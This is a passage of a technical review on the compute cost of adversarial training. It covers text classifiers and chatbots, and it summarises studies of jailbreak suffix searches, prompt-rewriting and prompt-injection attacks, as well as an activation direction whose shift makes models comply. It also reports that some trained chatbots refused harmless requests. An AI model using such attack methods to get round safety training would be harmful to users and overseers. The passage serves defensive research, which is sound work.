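Suppose a two-class model's score for the correct answer is 4 points above its score for the wrong one, which gives a probability of 98.2%. Deleting an important word cuts the lead to 2 and the probability to 88.1%, while deleting an unimportant word cuts the lead to 3.9 and the probability to 98.0%. Multiplying all the scores by 20 raises the leads to 80, 40 and 78, and the computer rounds all three probabilities to exactly 100%. The model's answers don't change, but both deletions now appear to have no effect.

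Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tested this effect on DeBERTa, a text model related to BERT. A model is miscalibrated when its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. The researchers made an ordinary classifier extremely overconfident by rescaling its scores, without changing its answers. Its accuracy under TextFooler's attacks rose from 17.8% to 54.4% on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film reviews, and from 31.6% to 84.8% on AG News. The rescaling also disrupted TextFooler's ranking of words, which had a correlation of only 0.29 with its ranking for the original model.

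Extreme underconfidence can have a similar effect because it keeps the probabilities close to an even split. An attack that follows gradients of the probabilities then has the same difficulty that Croce and Hein had seen with overconfident image models.

Overconfidence can also arise by accident. Raina and colleagues identified one cause as gradient normalization, which rescales the weight gradient to a fixed length at every update. The gradient would normally be small late in training, but normalization keeps the updates large, which presumably continues to push the scores apart. Clipping only unusually large gradients did not cause the problem.

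Their proposed check takes three steps:

1. Find the number $T$, called the temperature, that gives the lowest loss on held-out labelled texts when all scores are divided by it.
2. Attack the model with its scores divided by $T$.
3. Test the original model on the altered texts that the attack finds.

Dividing by a positive number never changes which score is highest, so a text that fools the rescaled model also fools the original. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes before and after the check.

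| Training | Usual test | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, scores made overconfident | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, gradient normalization | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD-5 | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| PGD-5, gradient normalization | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| FreeLB | 19.5% | 19.5% |

Fitting $T$ is quick, and it exposed every overconfident model in these tests, but it worked less well on underconfident ones. For those, Raina and colleagues search for the temperature at which an attack succeeds most often, which requires running the attack many times. Testing a model on texts that fooled a different model is a poor substitute. One overconfident model kept 52.5% accuracy on texts that had fooled an ordinary model, but only 18.4% after its temperature was adjusted.

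Li and colleagues found a similar illusion of robustness in SAFER, a defence that classifies many randomly reworded copies of a text and combines the answers. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack on AG News was 31.8% when it averaged the scores and 78.6% when it counted votes. The copies nearly always vote the same way, so changing one word rarely changes the vote count, which gives the attack little information. Li and colleagues recommend averaging the scores in all robustness tests.

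### Which results have passed the check

The gains from plain PGD and FreeLB on Rotten Tomatoes remained after the check, but they were small, at about two points under TextFooler. Under PWWS, another word-substitution attack, the gains were about six points for PGD and four for FreeLB. Raina and colleagues trained for five epochs and used five attack steps of length 0.03, so their PGD perturbations could be no longer than about 0.2. That limit is roughly the size of FAT's perturbations, so smaller perturbations don't explain why their gains were so much smaller than those reported for FAT.

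Yang and colleagues report no such check for FAT, and overconfidence could produce the pattern in its results. Between 10 and 30 epochs, accuracy under TextFooler rose by 19 to 33 points while clean accuracy stayed almost constant. Long fine-tuning often makes a model more confident, and FAT trained for three times as many epochs as the PGD runs it beat. Repeating the attacks after fitting a temperature would show how much of the gain is real. It would also be useful to compare FAT with an ordinary BERT trained for 30 epochs, since the one in the table was trained for only 10.

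Some evidence suggests that FAT's robustness is at least partly real. FAT kept 46.8% accuracy on IMDB under GBDA, an attack with full access to the model's gradients, while ordinary BERT kept 0.4%. But Yang and colleagues did not test PGD-trained models against GBDA, so this result doesn't show how many steps to use. FAT's lead over PGD at equal training time is well supported under the usual attacks, but its size remains uncertain until both have passed the check.

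A method that takes one pass per batch has produced a more robust classifier than PGD-5, which takes six. Raina and colleagues divided the model's scores by 200 during ordinary training, which forces the model to learn much larger differences between them. With gradient normalization added, accuracy under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes was 26.8% after the check, compared with 19.9% for PGD-5, although it varied by several points between runs. Clean accuracy was 87.6%, about a point lower than with ordinary training.

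### One team's choice

Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had to decide whether FreeLB was worth its extra passes for their entry in a language-processing competition. Their classifiers judge whether an argument is logically valid, regardless of whether its conclusion sounds plausible. In one part of the competition, the arguments also contained irrelevant statements that the model had to ignore.

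The team compared FreeLB with a consistency loss, which trains the model to give the same output for a simple argument and a more complicated rewording of it. For example, "All A are B" can become "If something is A, then it is B". The competition's score rewards accuracy and penalizes reliance on plausibility. In the part with irrelevant statements, the smaller model scored as follows:

| Training of the smaller model | Score |
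|---|---|
| Two losses against bias | 36.4 |
| The same, with a simpler consistency loss | 45.0 |
| The same, with the simpler consistency loss and FreeLB | 57.5 |
| The same two bias losses, with the final consistency loss | 57.5 |

The last two versions tied, and FreeLB's repeated passes would have multiplied the training time, so Shaikh and colleagues dropped FreeLB when they moved to a larger model. The larger model with the final consistency loss scored a perfect 100.

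This was a sensible choice for a team with limited computing power that could generate rewordings automatically. The tie is weak evidence about FreeLB in general, because the models' accuracy of 99.47% is what one error in 190 arguments would give, and the team never tried FreeLB on the larger model. The competition also didn't test resistance to attacks, so the tie only shows that FreeLB was unnecessary for accuracy on this task.

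## How many attack steps large language models need

For text classifiers, one embedding step per batch did at least as well as five at equal training time. The main methods for large language models still take eight or ten steps, but their purpose is somewhat different. They train a chatbot to keep refusing harmful requests when an attacker attempts a jailbreak, which means rewording a request or adding text to it so that the chatbot complies. The most direct test of fewer steps covers a single model with 2 billion parameters, so much of the evidence is indirect.

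### Searching over text

A training-time attack can't try every possible text, so it searches in rounds. In each round, it uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, runs the model on several hundred candidate prompts and keeps the best one.

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *HarmBench* (2024), was the first adversarial training method to make chatbots more robust against several attacks. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues count five rounds of R2D2's attack per harmful prompt, each with 513 forward passes and one backward pass, for a total of 2,570 passes through the model. Ten gradient steps on the embeddings take 20.

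Later searches are faster but still slow for training. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SecPO* that the fastest gradient-guided searches take about one GPU-minute per example. At that speed, attacking each of *SecPO*'s 19,157 training examples once would take about 320 GPU-hours.

### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the text search with PGD on the embeddings, an approach called continuous adversarial training. The attack is targeted. An ordinary attack on a classifier raises the loss on the right answer, whereas this one makes a particular harmful reply $\hat y$ more likely:

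$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\left(\delta_t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta_t)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the harmful prompt and $f_\theta$ gives the model's probability of a reply. Each token has its own $\ell_2$ budget, which in most runs was 0.05 to 0.1 times the model's average embedding length. The attack took ten steps.

Their first method, CAT, then trains the model with three terms:

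$$-\tfrac12\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) \;+\; \tfrac12\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The first term makes a refusal $y$ more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The refusal is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The third term trains on ordinary conversations $(x_u, y_u)$, without an attack, so that the model stays useful. These conversations make up seven out of eight training examples.

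The second term can fall without limit as the harmful reply's probability approaches zero. In early experiments it dominated training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a threshold below which further decreases have almost no effect.

Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It adapts a method for training a model to prefer one reply to another, and compares the model with its original version $f_{\theta_0}$:

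$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}, \qquad \min_\theta \left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2. This means the trained model's odds of refusing rather than giving the harmful reply should be $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as high under attack as the original model's odds without an attack. The loss rises again if $h$ exceeds the target, which discourages the model from refusing everything. Only the model in training receives the perturbed prompt, because training became unstable when the original model received it too.

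The cost comparison with R2D2 counts forward and backward runs separately:

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per attacked prompt | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Examples per weight update | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Of these, attacked | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Weight updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Total runs | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per update, one A100 | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

R2D2 took 299 times as many runs as CAPO and about 708 times as many as CAT. The timings are less reliable. R2D2 takes about 490 times as long as CAT per batch, but its batch is four times as large, so it takes about 120 times as long per example. CAPO and CAT, the two continuous methods, also have identical times, although a CAPO update should take about five times as many runs. At the listed speeds, training on one A100 would still take about 36 days for R2D2 and about 19 minutes for CAPO.

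Training on embeddings also made the models more robust to attacks on text. The next table shows attack success rates before and after training for two attacks, one that searches for a token suffix and one in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. The last column is the share of harmless requests the model answered. Each attack success rate comes from only 40 prompts, so one prompt changes it by 2.5 percentage points.

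| Model and method | Success of suffix search | Success of rewriting | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 27.5% → 12.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 97.5% → 90% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |
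| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 87.5% → 10% | 100% → 99% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% |

An R2D2 model related to Zephyr resisted every suffix search, but rewriting the prompts succeeded on 60% of them according to the full results table, or 40% according to the main text. The model answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests. Most of its harmful training prompts were blunt commands, and it had apparently learned to refuse commands. For example, it refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked politely.

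Standard knowledge tests did not reveal this because they leave out the formatting that marks a user's message in a chat. With that formatting, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions, and the Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217.

### Ten steps, one step and none

To test whether fine-tuning a model to refuse improves robustness without an attack during training, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini with the preference loss on unperturbed prompts. The suffix search's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3, a change of one prompt in each case. A second preference loss did no better. CAPO's gains therefore seem to come from the attack.

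They also trained Gemma-2B with a single attack step equal in size to the whole budget. The table shows how the results for this version and the ten-step version differ from those of the original model. MMLU tests broad knowledge, and ARC tests school science.

| Measure | One step, change in points | Ten steps, change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Success of suffix search | −62.5 | −52.5 |
| MMLU | −2.5 | −1.4 |
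| ARC, easier part | −4.6 | −2.6 |
| ARC, harder part | −5.0 | −4.4 |

The suffix search still succeeded on three of 40 prompts after one-step training and on seven after ten-step training. Chance could easily produce that difference, so Xhonneux and colleagues fairly describe the robustness as "comparable". The one-step model did slightly worse on all three ability tests, but its training kept the other settings from the ten-step version, so tuning them might close that gap.

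This result favours single-step training, but it comes from a small experiment on one model with one kind of test attack. The suffix search differs from the training attack, so the model is unlikely to have merely learned to defeat its own single step. The experiment doesn't include a ten-step embedding attack, which would be the natural check for catastrophic overfitting. It also leaves out the rewriting attack, which was the harder one for several of the ten-step models.

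Cutting the attack from ten steps to one saves more compute when a method attacks more of its examples. CAPO attacks all of them, so the cut reduces its total number of runs to a quarter. CAT attacks one in eight and uses much of its compute on ordinary conversations, so its total falls only to about half. A developer using CAT therefore has less reason to risk a weaker attack.

### Attacking an inner layer

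Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations at a chosen layer instead of its embeddings. Write $H$ for the activations at that layer when the model reads $x$. For a classifier, training minimizes

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon} L(\theta, H+\delta, y)$$

where $L(\theta, H+\delta, y)$ is the loss when the rest of the model continues from the perturbed activations, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the attacked loss. PGD finds $\delta$ as before. Each step is slightly cheaper than an embedding step because the backward run can stop at the attacked layer. For chatbots, the attack usually pushes towards a fixed harmful reply, as in CAT.

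In July 2026, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* compared four methods on language models adapted to classify text. The table shows its results for Llama-3.1-8B on IMDB film reviews, with compute in trillions of floating-point operations per 512-token training example.

| Training | Attack steps | Clean accuracy | Success of suffix search | Compute per example |
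|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 98% | 97% | – |
| R2D2 | text search | 100% | 58% | 3,750.4 |
| CAT | 10 | 98% | 8% | 184.5 |
| Latent training | 8 | 95% | 2% | 167.0 |
| Pruned surrogate | 8 | 98% | 15% | 139.8 |

Latent training was the most robust and used about 1/22 of R2D2's compute. But it updated all the weights and used the best of several layers and budgets, whereas CAT trained only small low-rank matrices, so the six-point gap between latent training and CAT is weak evidence on whether an inner layer is a better place to attack. R2D2 might also have done better with more rounds of training. On Qwen-2.5-3B, a smaller model, CAT and R2D2 tied at 35%, the surrogate method reached 26% and latent training 10%.

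The surrogate method reduces the compute needed for each attack step. It ranks the units in the model's feed-forward blocks by activation times gradient, which estimates how much each one affects the loss. It then removes the lowest-ranked quarter, runs PGD on this smaller copy and applies the resulting perturbation to the full model. The method depends on the ranking. On Pythia-1.4B, the suffix search succeeded 33% of the time after training with this copy, compared with 95% when the removed quarter was chosen at random. When half the units were removed by rank, the search succeeded 89% of the time, because attacks computed on the smaller copy no longer worked well on the full model.

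The method also updates only a small add-on, at most 0.02% of the model's size. This probably reduces robustness more than the pruning does. On Pythia, the attack success rate was 14% with ordinary latent training, 26% with the add-on alone, and 33% with both the add-on and the pruned copy.

The comparison doesn't include the simpler option of taking fewer attack steps. The attack uses about two-thirds of latent training's compute. By the paper's formula, going from eight steps to six on Llama-3.1-8B would lower compute from 167 to about 139, the same as the surrogate method, and a single step would lower it to about 68. The surrogate method loses 13 points of robustness, so six steps would be the better choice unless dropping two steps lost more than that. The surrogate method would still have its large memory saving.

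### Replacing the attack with one forward run

Refusal-feature training does without gradient steps altogether. It relies on an earlier finding that one direction in a chatbot's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Let $h(x)$ be the activations at some layer. The method computes the perturbation from two averages:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[h(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[h(x)]$$

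Adding $\delta$ moves a harmful prompt's activations towards those of a typical harmless prompt, and the model tends to comply. Training then teaches it to refuse despite this perturbation. For example, if harmless prompts average $(1, 3)$ in two dimensions and harmful ones average $(4, 2)$, then $\delta = (1, 3) - (4, 2) = (-3, 1)$ for every harmful prompt. The method needs a forward pass to get the activations but no backward pass.

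*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed its one-run method at 0.24 seconds per perturbation, 3.5 times as fast as the 0.85 seconds for latent training aimed at a fixed harmful reply. Ten attack steps take 20 runs, so the speedup should be much larger. Both timings probably include some fixed overhead.

The attack that used less compute worked about as well. The next table averages the scores Chen, Wang and colleagues report for seven kinds of jailbreak, from 0 (no harmful help) to 100 (full compliance).

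| Model | Original | Latent training, fixed target | Refusal-feature training | Target-free training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 8.9 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 12.1 | 5.3 |

Refusal-feature training was slightly better on two models and slightly worse on the third. It also refused fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous (30% compared with 38% on Llama-3-8B). Both methods were baselines in this study, so the team had no obvious reason to favour either. This comparison is better evidence against long inner attacks than the one-step Gemma experiment, because it covers three models and a range of jailbreaks. It doesn't show that one *gradient* step would do as well, because averaging over many prompts gives a direction already known to weaken refusals.

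The last column shows the team's own method, which computes 64 perturbations together and rewards them for changing the model's behaviour in different ways. For example, one might make the model answer in code and another in a character's voice. Computing all 64 takes about 0.77 seconds, less than computing a single perturbation aimed at a fixed reply, but it needs roughly 64 times as much memory for activations.

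Variety seems to matter more here than the number of attack steps. In one ten-step run, the average harmfulness of the outputs, on a scale of 0 to 1, rose from 0.11 to 0.21 after the first step and 0.56 after the second, then stayed between 0.48 and 0.54. The later steps made the harmful replies somewhat more varied but no more harmful. One step would have been too few for this attack, which starts from random directions, but three might have been nearly as good as ten.

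In a separate test on Qwen, training on the 64 most dissimilar of 512 perturbations gave about the same robustness as training on all 512. Training on a single perturbation aimed at a fixed reply gave clearly less. A developer with compute for more inner steps may therefore gain more by using it to train on dissimilar perturbations.

### From embeddings to text

All these savings depend on robustness to continuous perturbations carrying over to text, and the results for CAT and CAPO show that it often does. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under the suffix search. This evidence is limited because it comes from only four models, all versions of Gemma, and the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation this strong gives with a sample of that size.

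*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* studies a simplified transformer with linear attention that reads worked examples of a regression problem and predicts the next answer. It proves an upper bound on this model's error when an attacker alters some of the examples. The bound falls as training allows larger perturbations to the embeddings.

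The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. If a singular value is 3, an input change of length 1 in that direction becomes an embedding change of length 3, which may far exceed the training budget. Very small singular values are also harmful. The paper therefore modifies CAT to penalize variance in the singular values, and reports a better balance of robustness and usefulness across six language models and six attacks.

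The proof covers a linear model that solves regression problems, which is very different from a chatbot, so it shows only that such a transfer is possible. It also doesn't establish how many attack steps are needed, because it assumes that training uses the worst perturbation within the budget.

The transfer fails in some experiments. After CAT, prompt-rewriting attacks still succeeded on 77.5% of prompts against Mistral-7B. The July 2026 comparison includes a password-checking task with inputs of only 12 to 20 tokens, so a ten-token suffix changes much of the input. The suffix search succeeded 92% of the time against undefended Pythia-1.4B, 88% after latent training, and 4% after R2D2. The small shifts that latent training makes to existing activations may not resemble such a large addition. If so, more steps within the same budget wouldn't help.

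One response is to train on both kinds of attack, as MixAT (Dékány et al., 2025) does with jailbreak prompts and perturbed embeddings. Finding or generating the jailbreak prompts offsets some of the computation saved by training on perturbed embeddings.

A study from October 2026 found no benefit from continuous attacks in a related problem, prompt injection, where the user is honest but an email or web page that the model reads contains an attacker's instructions. Chen, Peng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to ignore such instructions. As a baseline, they used fixed attack text written from templates before training. In six other runs, they inserted ten extra embeddings into the injected text and optimized them for five or ten steps to make the model obey. In the table of results, MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

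| Training attack | Steps | Attack success | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% |
| Fixed text | – | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Embeddings at random places | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| Embeddings at random places | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Embeddings between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| Embeddings between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
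| Embeddings at the end | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
| Embeddings at the end | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

Ten steps gave more robustness than five in all three positions, but lower scores on MMLU-Pro and, in every case, on GSM8K. This comparison can't show whether the extra robustness came from a better search or a larger perturbation, a problem it shares with the unprojected attacks on text classifiers. The description of the set-up includes no limit on the perturbation's size, and the optimizer moves each number by a similar amount at every step, so ten steps allow roughly twice the change of five.

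The results also don't show that fixed text is the better defence, because the test attacks in the table were fixed too, and similar in style to the baseline's training text. An attacker that could adapt and try up to 800 versions succeeded against the fixed-text model on 89.1% of examples. Chen, Peng and colleagues report no adaptive test of the six continuous versions, so it is unknown whether they would have held up better. The experiment does show that inserting optimized embeddings is not always an improvement and can badly damage a model's other abilities.

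The team went back to searching over text. For each training example, another language model proposed injections and refined them over 240 attempts, while a third model judged the results. Training took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. With the same loss as the fixed-text model, the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 89.1% to 29.2%. A new loss, which much like CAPO compares the model with the original model's behaviour on clean text, reduced it further to 12.3%.

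Developers can also reuse the attack text. Chen, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on the injections they had found for Llama, a model less than a third its size. This took 56 GPU-hours with no new search, and the same adaptive attack succeeded on 13.3% of examples, compared with 93.7% after training on fixed templates. The older loss left the rate at 60.9%, so the choice of loss mattered even more than it had for Llama. Text search is still far too slow to repeat for every model and every update, but developers who can reuse its results have less need to replace it with embedding steps.

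## What weight perturbation adds in language models

The chatbot training methods described so far perturb text, embeddings or activations, but not weights. In image models, perturbing the weights as well reduced robust overfitting and raised robust accuracy. Developers of language models also perturb weights, but mostly to make a model more accurate on ordinary new text. Only one of the studies below attacks a trained text classifier, and it uses a method related to AWP.

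The gains from weight perturbation in image models may not carry over to text classifiers, which may have much less robust overfitting to reduce. Yang and colleagues saw little sign of robust overfitting in their longest runs.

### AWP without the input attack

The method in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* attacks the inputs before it perturbs the weights. People who fine-tune DeBERTa and similar models usually skip the input attack. They typically fine-tune normally for about an epoch, then use each unaltered batch to compute an adversarial perturbation of the weights, often only selected ones.

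Starting late probably helps because fine-tuning begins with a new, random output layer, whose early gradients have little to do with the model's final solution. In a five-epoch run with AWP from the second epoch, each text takes nine passes instead of five. FGM on the embeddings takes ten if it runs from the start, so the two need about the same amount of compute.

Many implementations select weights crudely, perturbing the weight matrices and skipping the bias terms. Competition code often limits each weight's change separately, to a fraction $\kappa$ of that weight's size, whereas the original method limits only the length of a whole layer's change. For a layer with weights $(3, 4)$, a budget of 0.005 and a gradient pointing along the first weight, the original method moves the layer to $(3.025, 4)$. With $\kappa = 0.005$, the first weight can't go beyond 3.015, and a weight of zero couldn't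 move at all.

If the selected weights include the embedding table, AWP perturbs embeddings, but it shifts a word's embedding identically wherever the word occurs in the batch. FGM and PGD can shift the same word's embedding in different directions in different texts, or even at two places in one sentence.

### How AWP spread through Kaggle

AWP owes much of its use in text models to Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. *A Journey Through Kaggle Text Data Competitions From 2021 to 2023* (2023) reviews 27 write-ups, by the top three teams in each of nine competitions. It finds early use of AWP in a contest on the sentiment of tweets, by an entry that placed 272nd, and then in at least five of the top-three solutions:

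| Competition | Started | Place | What the team reported about AWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking up the structure of student essays | December 2021 | 1st | gain of about 0.01 |
| Finding symptoms in medical students' notes | February 2022 | 1st | gain of 0.002 |
| Matching phrases from patents | March 2022 | 1st | five epochs with AWP from the second worked best |
| Matching phrases from patents | March 2022 | 3rd | gain of 0.001 |
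| Rating arguments in student essays | May 2022 | 3rd | gain of about 0.01; steadier and longer training |

The gains are in scores on each competition's own metric, none of which involves an attack. The scores were measured by cross-validation, which means training on part of the labelled data and testing on the rest.

In Weights & Biases' *How To Build an Efficient NLP Model*, a member of the team that came seventh in the last of these contests recalls that a teammate recommended AWP to stabilize training, and credits the winner of the December 2021 contest with bringing it to Kaggle. The team's validation loss had been jumping around. The competitor, who had not yet read the theory, reports "a huge boost" after an overnight run with AWP, but also says that AWP needed tuning and a longer run, so some of the boost may have come from those.

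*Automated Scoring of Clinical Patient Notes* (Yaneva, Suen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,471 teams took part in the contest on medical students' notes and that the top three scored 0.89456, 0.89432 and 0.89384. The winner's reported AWP gain of 0.002 is nearly three times the gap between first and third place, so a competitor has good reason to use AWP. The gain matters much less in practical use. Yaneva and colleagues built a single DeBERTa model without AWP or the winners' large ensembles, scored 0.869, and judged the loss of about 0.026 to have no practical significance. They list further pretraining on unlabelled notes, pseudo-labelling and multi-task learning among the key approaches, but not AWP.

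These reports are also a biased sample, because competitors try dozens of techniques (the Weights & Biases author ran 661 experiments in six weeks) and write up the ones that seemed to help. I expect the average gain across everyone who tried AWP to be smaller than the gains in the table.

### The essay-scoring study

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Essay Scoring with Adversarial Weights Perturbation and Metric-specific AttentionPooling*, tested how AWP's settings affect DeBERTa on essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Human raters scored each essay from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, on six qualities such as grammar and cohesion. The error is the root mean squared difference between the model's scores and the raters' scores, averaged over the six qualities.

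| Model | Pooling | AWP | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large | shared | yes | 0.4542 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | shared | yes | 0.4496 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | shared | yes | 0.4473 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | separate for each quality | no | 0.4477 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | separate for each quality | yes | 0.4457 |

Pooling combines the model's outputs for all the words into one vector. The last two rows show the effect of AWP alone, which lowered the error by 0.0020, or 0.4%. Separate pooling lowered it by 0.0016, and moving from DeBERTa-large to v3-large lowered it by 0.0069. Huang and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation but don't report the spread between folds or repeated runs, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

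They single out the size of the weight step and the limit on the perturbation as the settings that matter, but don't report scores for different values of either. They started AWP at epoch 2 and don't compare other starting points. They also don't report training times or test the model under attack. A gain of 0.002 is far from enough to support their explanation that AWP keeps the model out of poor local optima and helps it converge towards the global one.

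In *Автоматическая оценка знаний студента по его сочинению с помощью языковых моделей*, a Russian conference abstract on scoring learners' essays with language models, Nikitchenko (2024) tested more of AWP's settings on DeBERTa-v3, varying the perturbation size, the number of gradient steps, the probability of applying AWP and the starting epoch. AWP combined with a form of weight averaging generalized better than either alone, but the abstract gives no scores. Nikitchenko also reports that lower-precision arithmetic, batching essays by length and similar engineering made cross-validation 5.3 times faster, which would more than offset the time added by AWP's second pass.

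### Sharpness-aware minimization

AWP on unaltered inputs is close to a method that Foret and colleagues designed for ordinary generalization in 2020, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). With $g$ as the gradient of the batch's loss for all the weights together, SAM computes

$$v = \rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

and then updates the original weights with the gradient taken at $\theta+v$. The budget $\rho$ is a fixed length for the whole network, whereas AWP sets one for each layer in proportion to the layer's weights.

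Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021) tested SAM on T5, a family of models that treat every language task as turning one text into another, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*. The table shows scores without and with SAM. SuperGLUE is a harder successor to GLUE, and Natural Questions here tests whether the model can answer factual questions from memory.

| T5 size | SuperGLUE | SuperGLUE, 5% of the training data | GLUE | Natural Questions, exact answers |
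|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million | 67.7 → 68.4 | 50.2 → 51.9 | 79.8 → 79.9 | 12.4 → 13.1 |
| 250 million | 75.3 → 78.5 | 52.9 → 56.7 | 84.7 → 85.1 | 18.1 → 20.6 |
| 800 million | 84.3 → 84.6 | 62.8 → 64.3 | 86.2 → 88.3 | 22.3 → 25.0 |
| 3 billion | 87.2 → 89.1 | 75.9 → 77.0 | 89.9 → 90.2 | 27.5 → 28.8 |

Every overall score rose, and the gains didn't shrink steadily with model size. Bahri and colleagues ran each configuration once and chose $\rho$ by its SuperGLUE score, so gains of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence. The question-answering results are stronger evidence because the team reused the same $\rho$ and SAM still improved scores at every size. On a multilingual question-answering test, the gains were under a point.

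SAM's gain was larger with 5% of the SuperGLUE training data than with all of it for three of the four model sizes. On trivia questions with 5% of the data, however, SAM lowered the largest model's rate of exact answers from 15.3% to 14.5%. Across the question-answering tasks, the relative gain tended to peak at around 20% of the data.

Full SAM doubles the number of passes. Bahri and colleagues reduced the extra computation by calculating $v$ from a quarter of each batch, which made training only about 25% slower than normal. Even a very rough estimate of the worst direction gave most of the benefit. For the 250-million-weight model, the SuperGLUE score was 75.3 without SAM, 77.8 when $v$ came from 8 of the 128 examples, 78.5 with 32 and 78.8 with all 128.

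The study has no embedding-attack baseline, such as FreeLB. FreeLB's overall GLUE gains on BERT and RoBERTa were in the same range as SAM's on T5, but the models and test sets differ. SAM uses less compute, with 1.25 passes per batch compared with FreeLB's two or three.

### One perturbation for the whole batch

SAM and AWP have a weakness that embedding attacks don't, because they apply the same weight change to every example in the batch. Suppose a model has a single weight, and the loss gradients for two examples are 3 and −1. The average gradient is 1, so SAM raises the weight by $\rho$. The first loss rises by $3\rho$ and the second falls by $\rho$, so the average rises by $\rho$. Choosing a direction for each example separately would raise the average by $2\rho$.

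Perturbing the weights separately for each example is impractical, since each example would need its own copy of the model and the hardware could no longer process the batch together. It is easy to perturb each example's embeddings instead, because all the texts still run through the same weights.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting*, approximate the separate changes by weighting the examples before computing the shared one. They add a small random change $r$ to the weights, subtract it, and give example $i$, with loss $l_i$, the weight

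$$\frac{\left|\,l_i(\theta+r) + l_i(\theta-r) - 2\,l_i(\theta)\,\right|}{\left|\,l_i(\theta+r) - l_i(\theta-r)\,\right|}$$

with a small floor under the denominator to prevent division by zero. The numerator measures curvature and the denominator slope, so examples whose gradients change fastest count most. This takes three extra forward runs and, on average, 18% more compute than SAM. Zhou and colleagues report consistent improvements over SAM on GLUE, sentence similarity and summarization. Like Bahri and colleagues, they were after generalization.

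### The duality argument

If changing the weights and changing the inputs have similar effects inside a network, SAM might improve robustness without attacking any input. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, make this argument from a single linear layer, which turns an input $x$ into $Wx$. An input change $\delta$ and a weight change $\Delta$ give

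$$W(x+\delta) = Wx + W\delta, \qquad (W+\Delta)x = Wx + \Delta x$$

Either way, the later layers receive $Wx$ plus a disturbance. For any one input the match can be exact, since choosing

$$\Delta = \frac{W\delta\,x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}$$

makes $\Delta x$ equal to $W\delta$. The match fails for other inputs. If $W$ is the identity matrix, $x = (2, 0)$ and $\delta = (0, 0.1)$, this $\Delta$ shifts the output for $x$ by $(0, 0.1)$ but does nothing to the input $(0, 2)$. Since SAM uses one $\Delta$ for the whole batch, it can imitate an input attack on some examples without imitating one on all of them.

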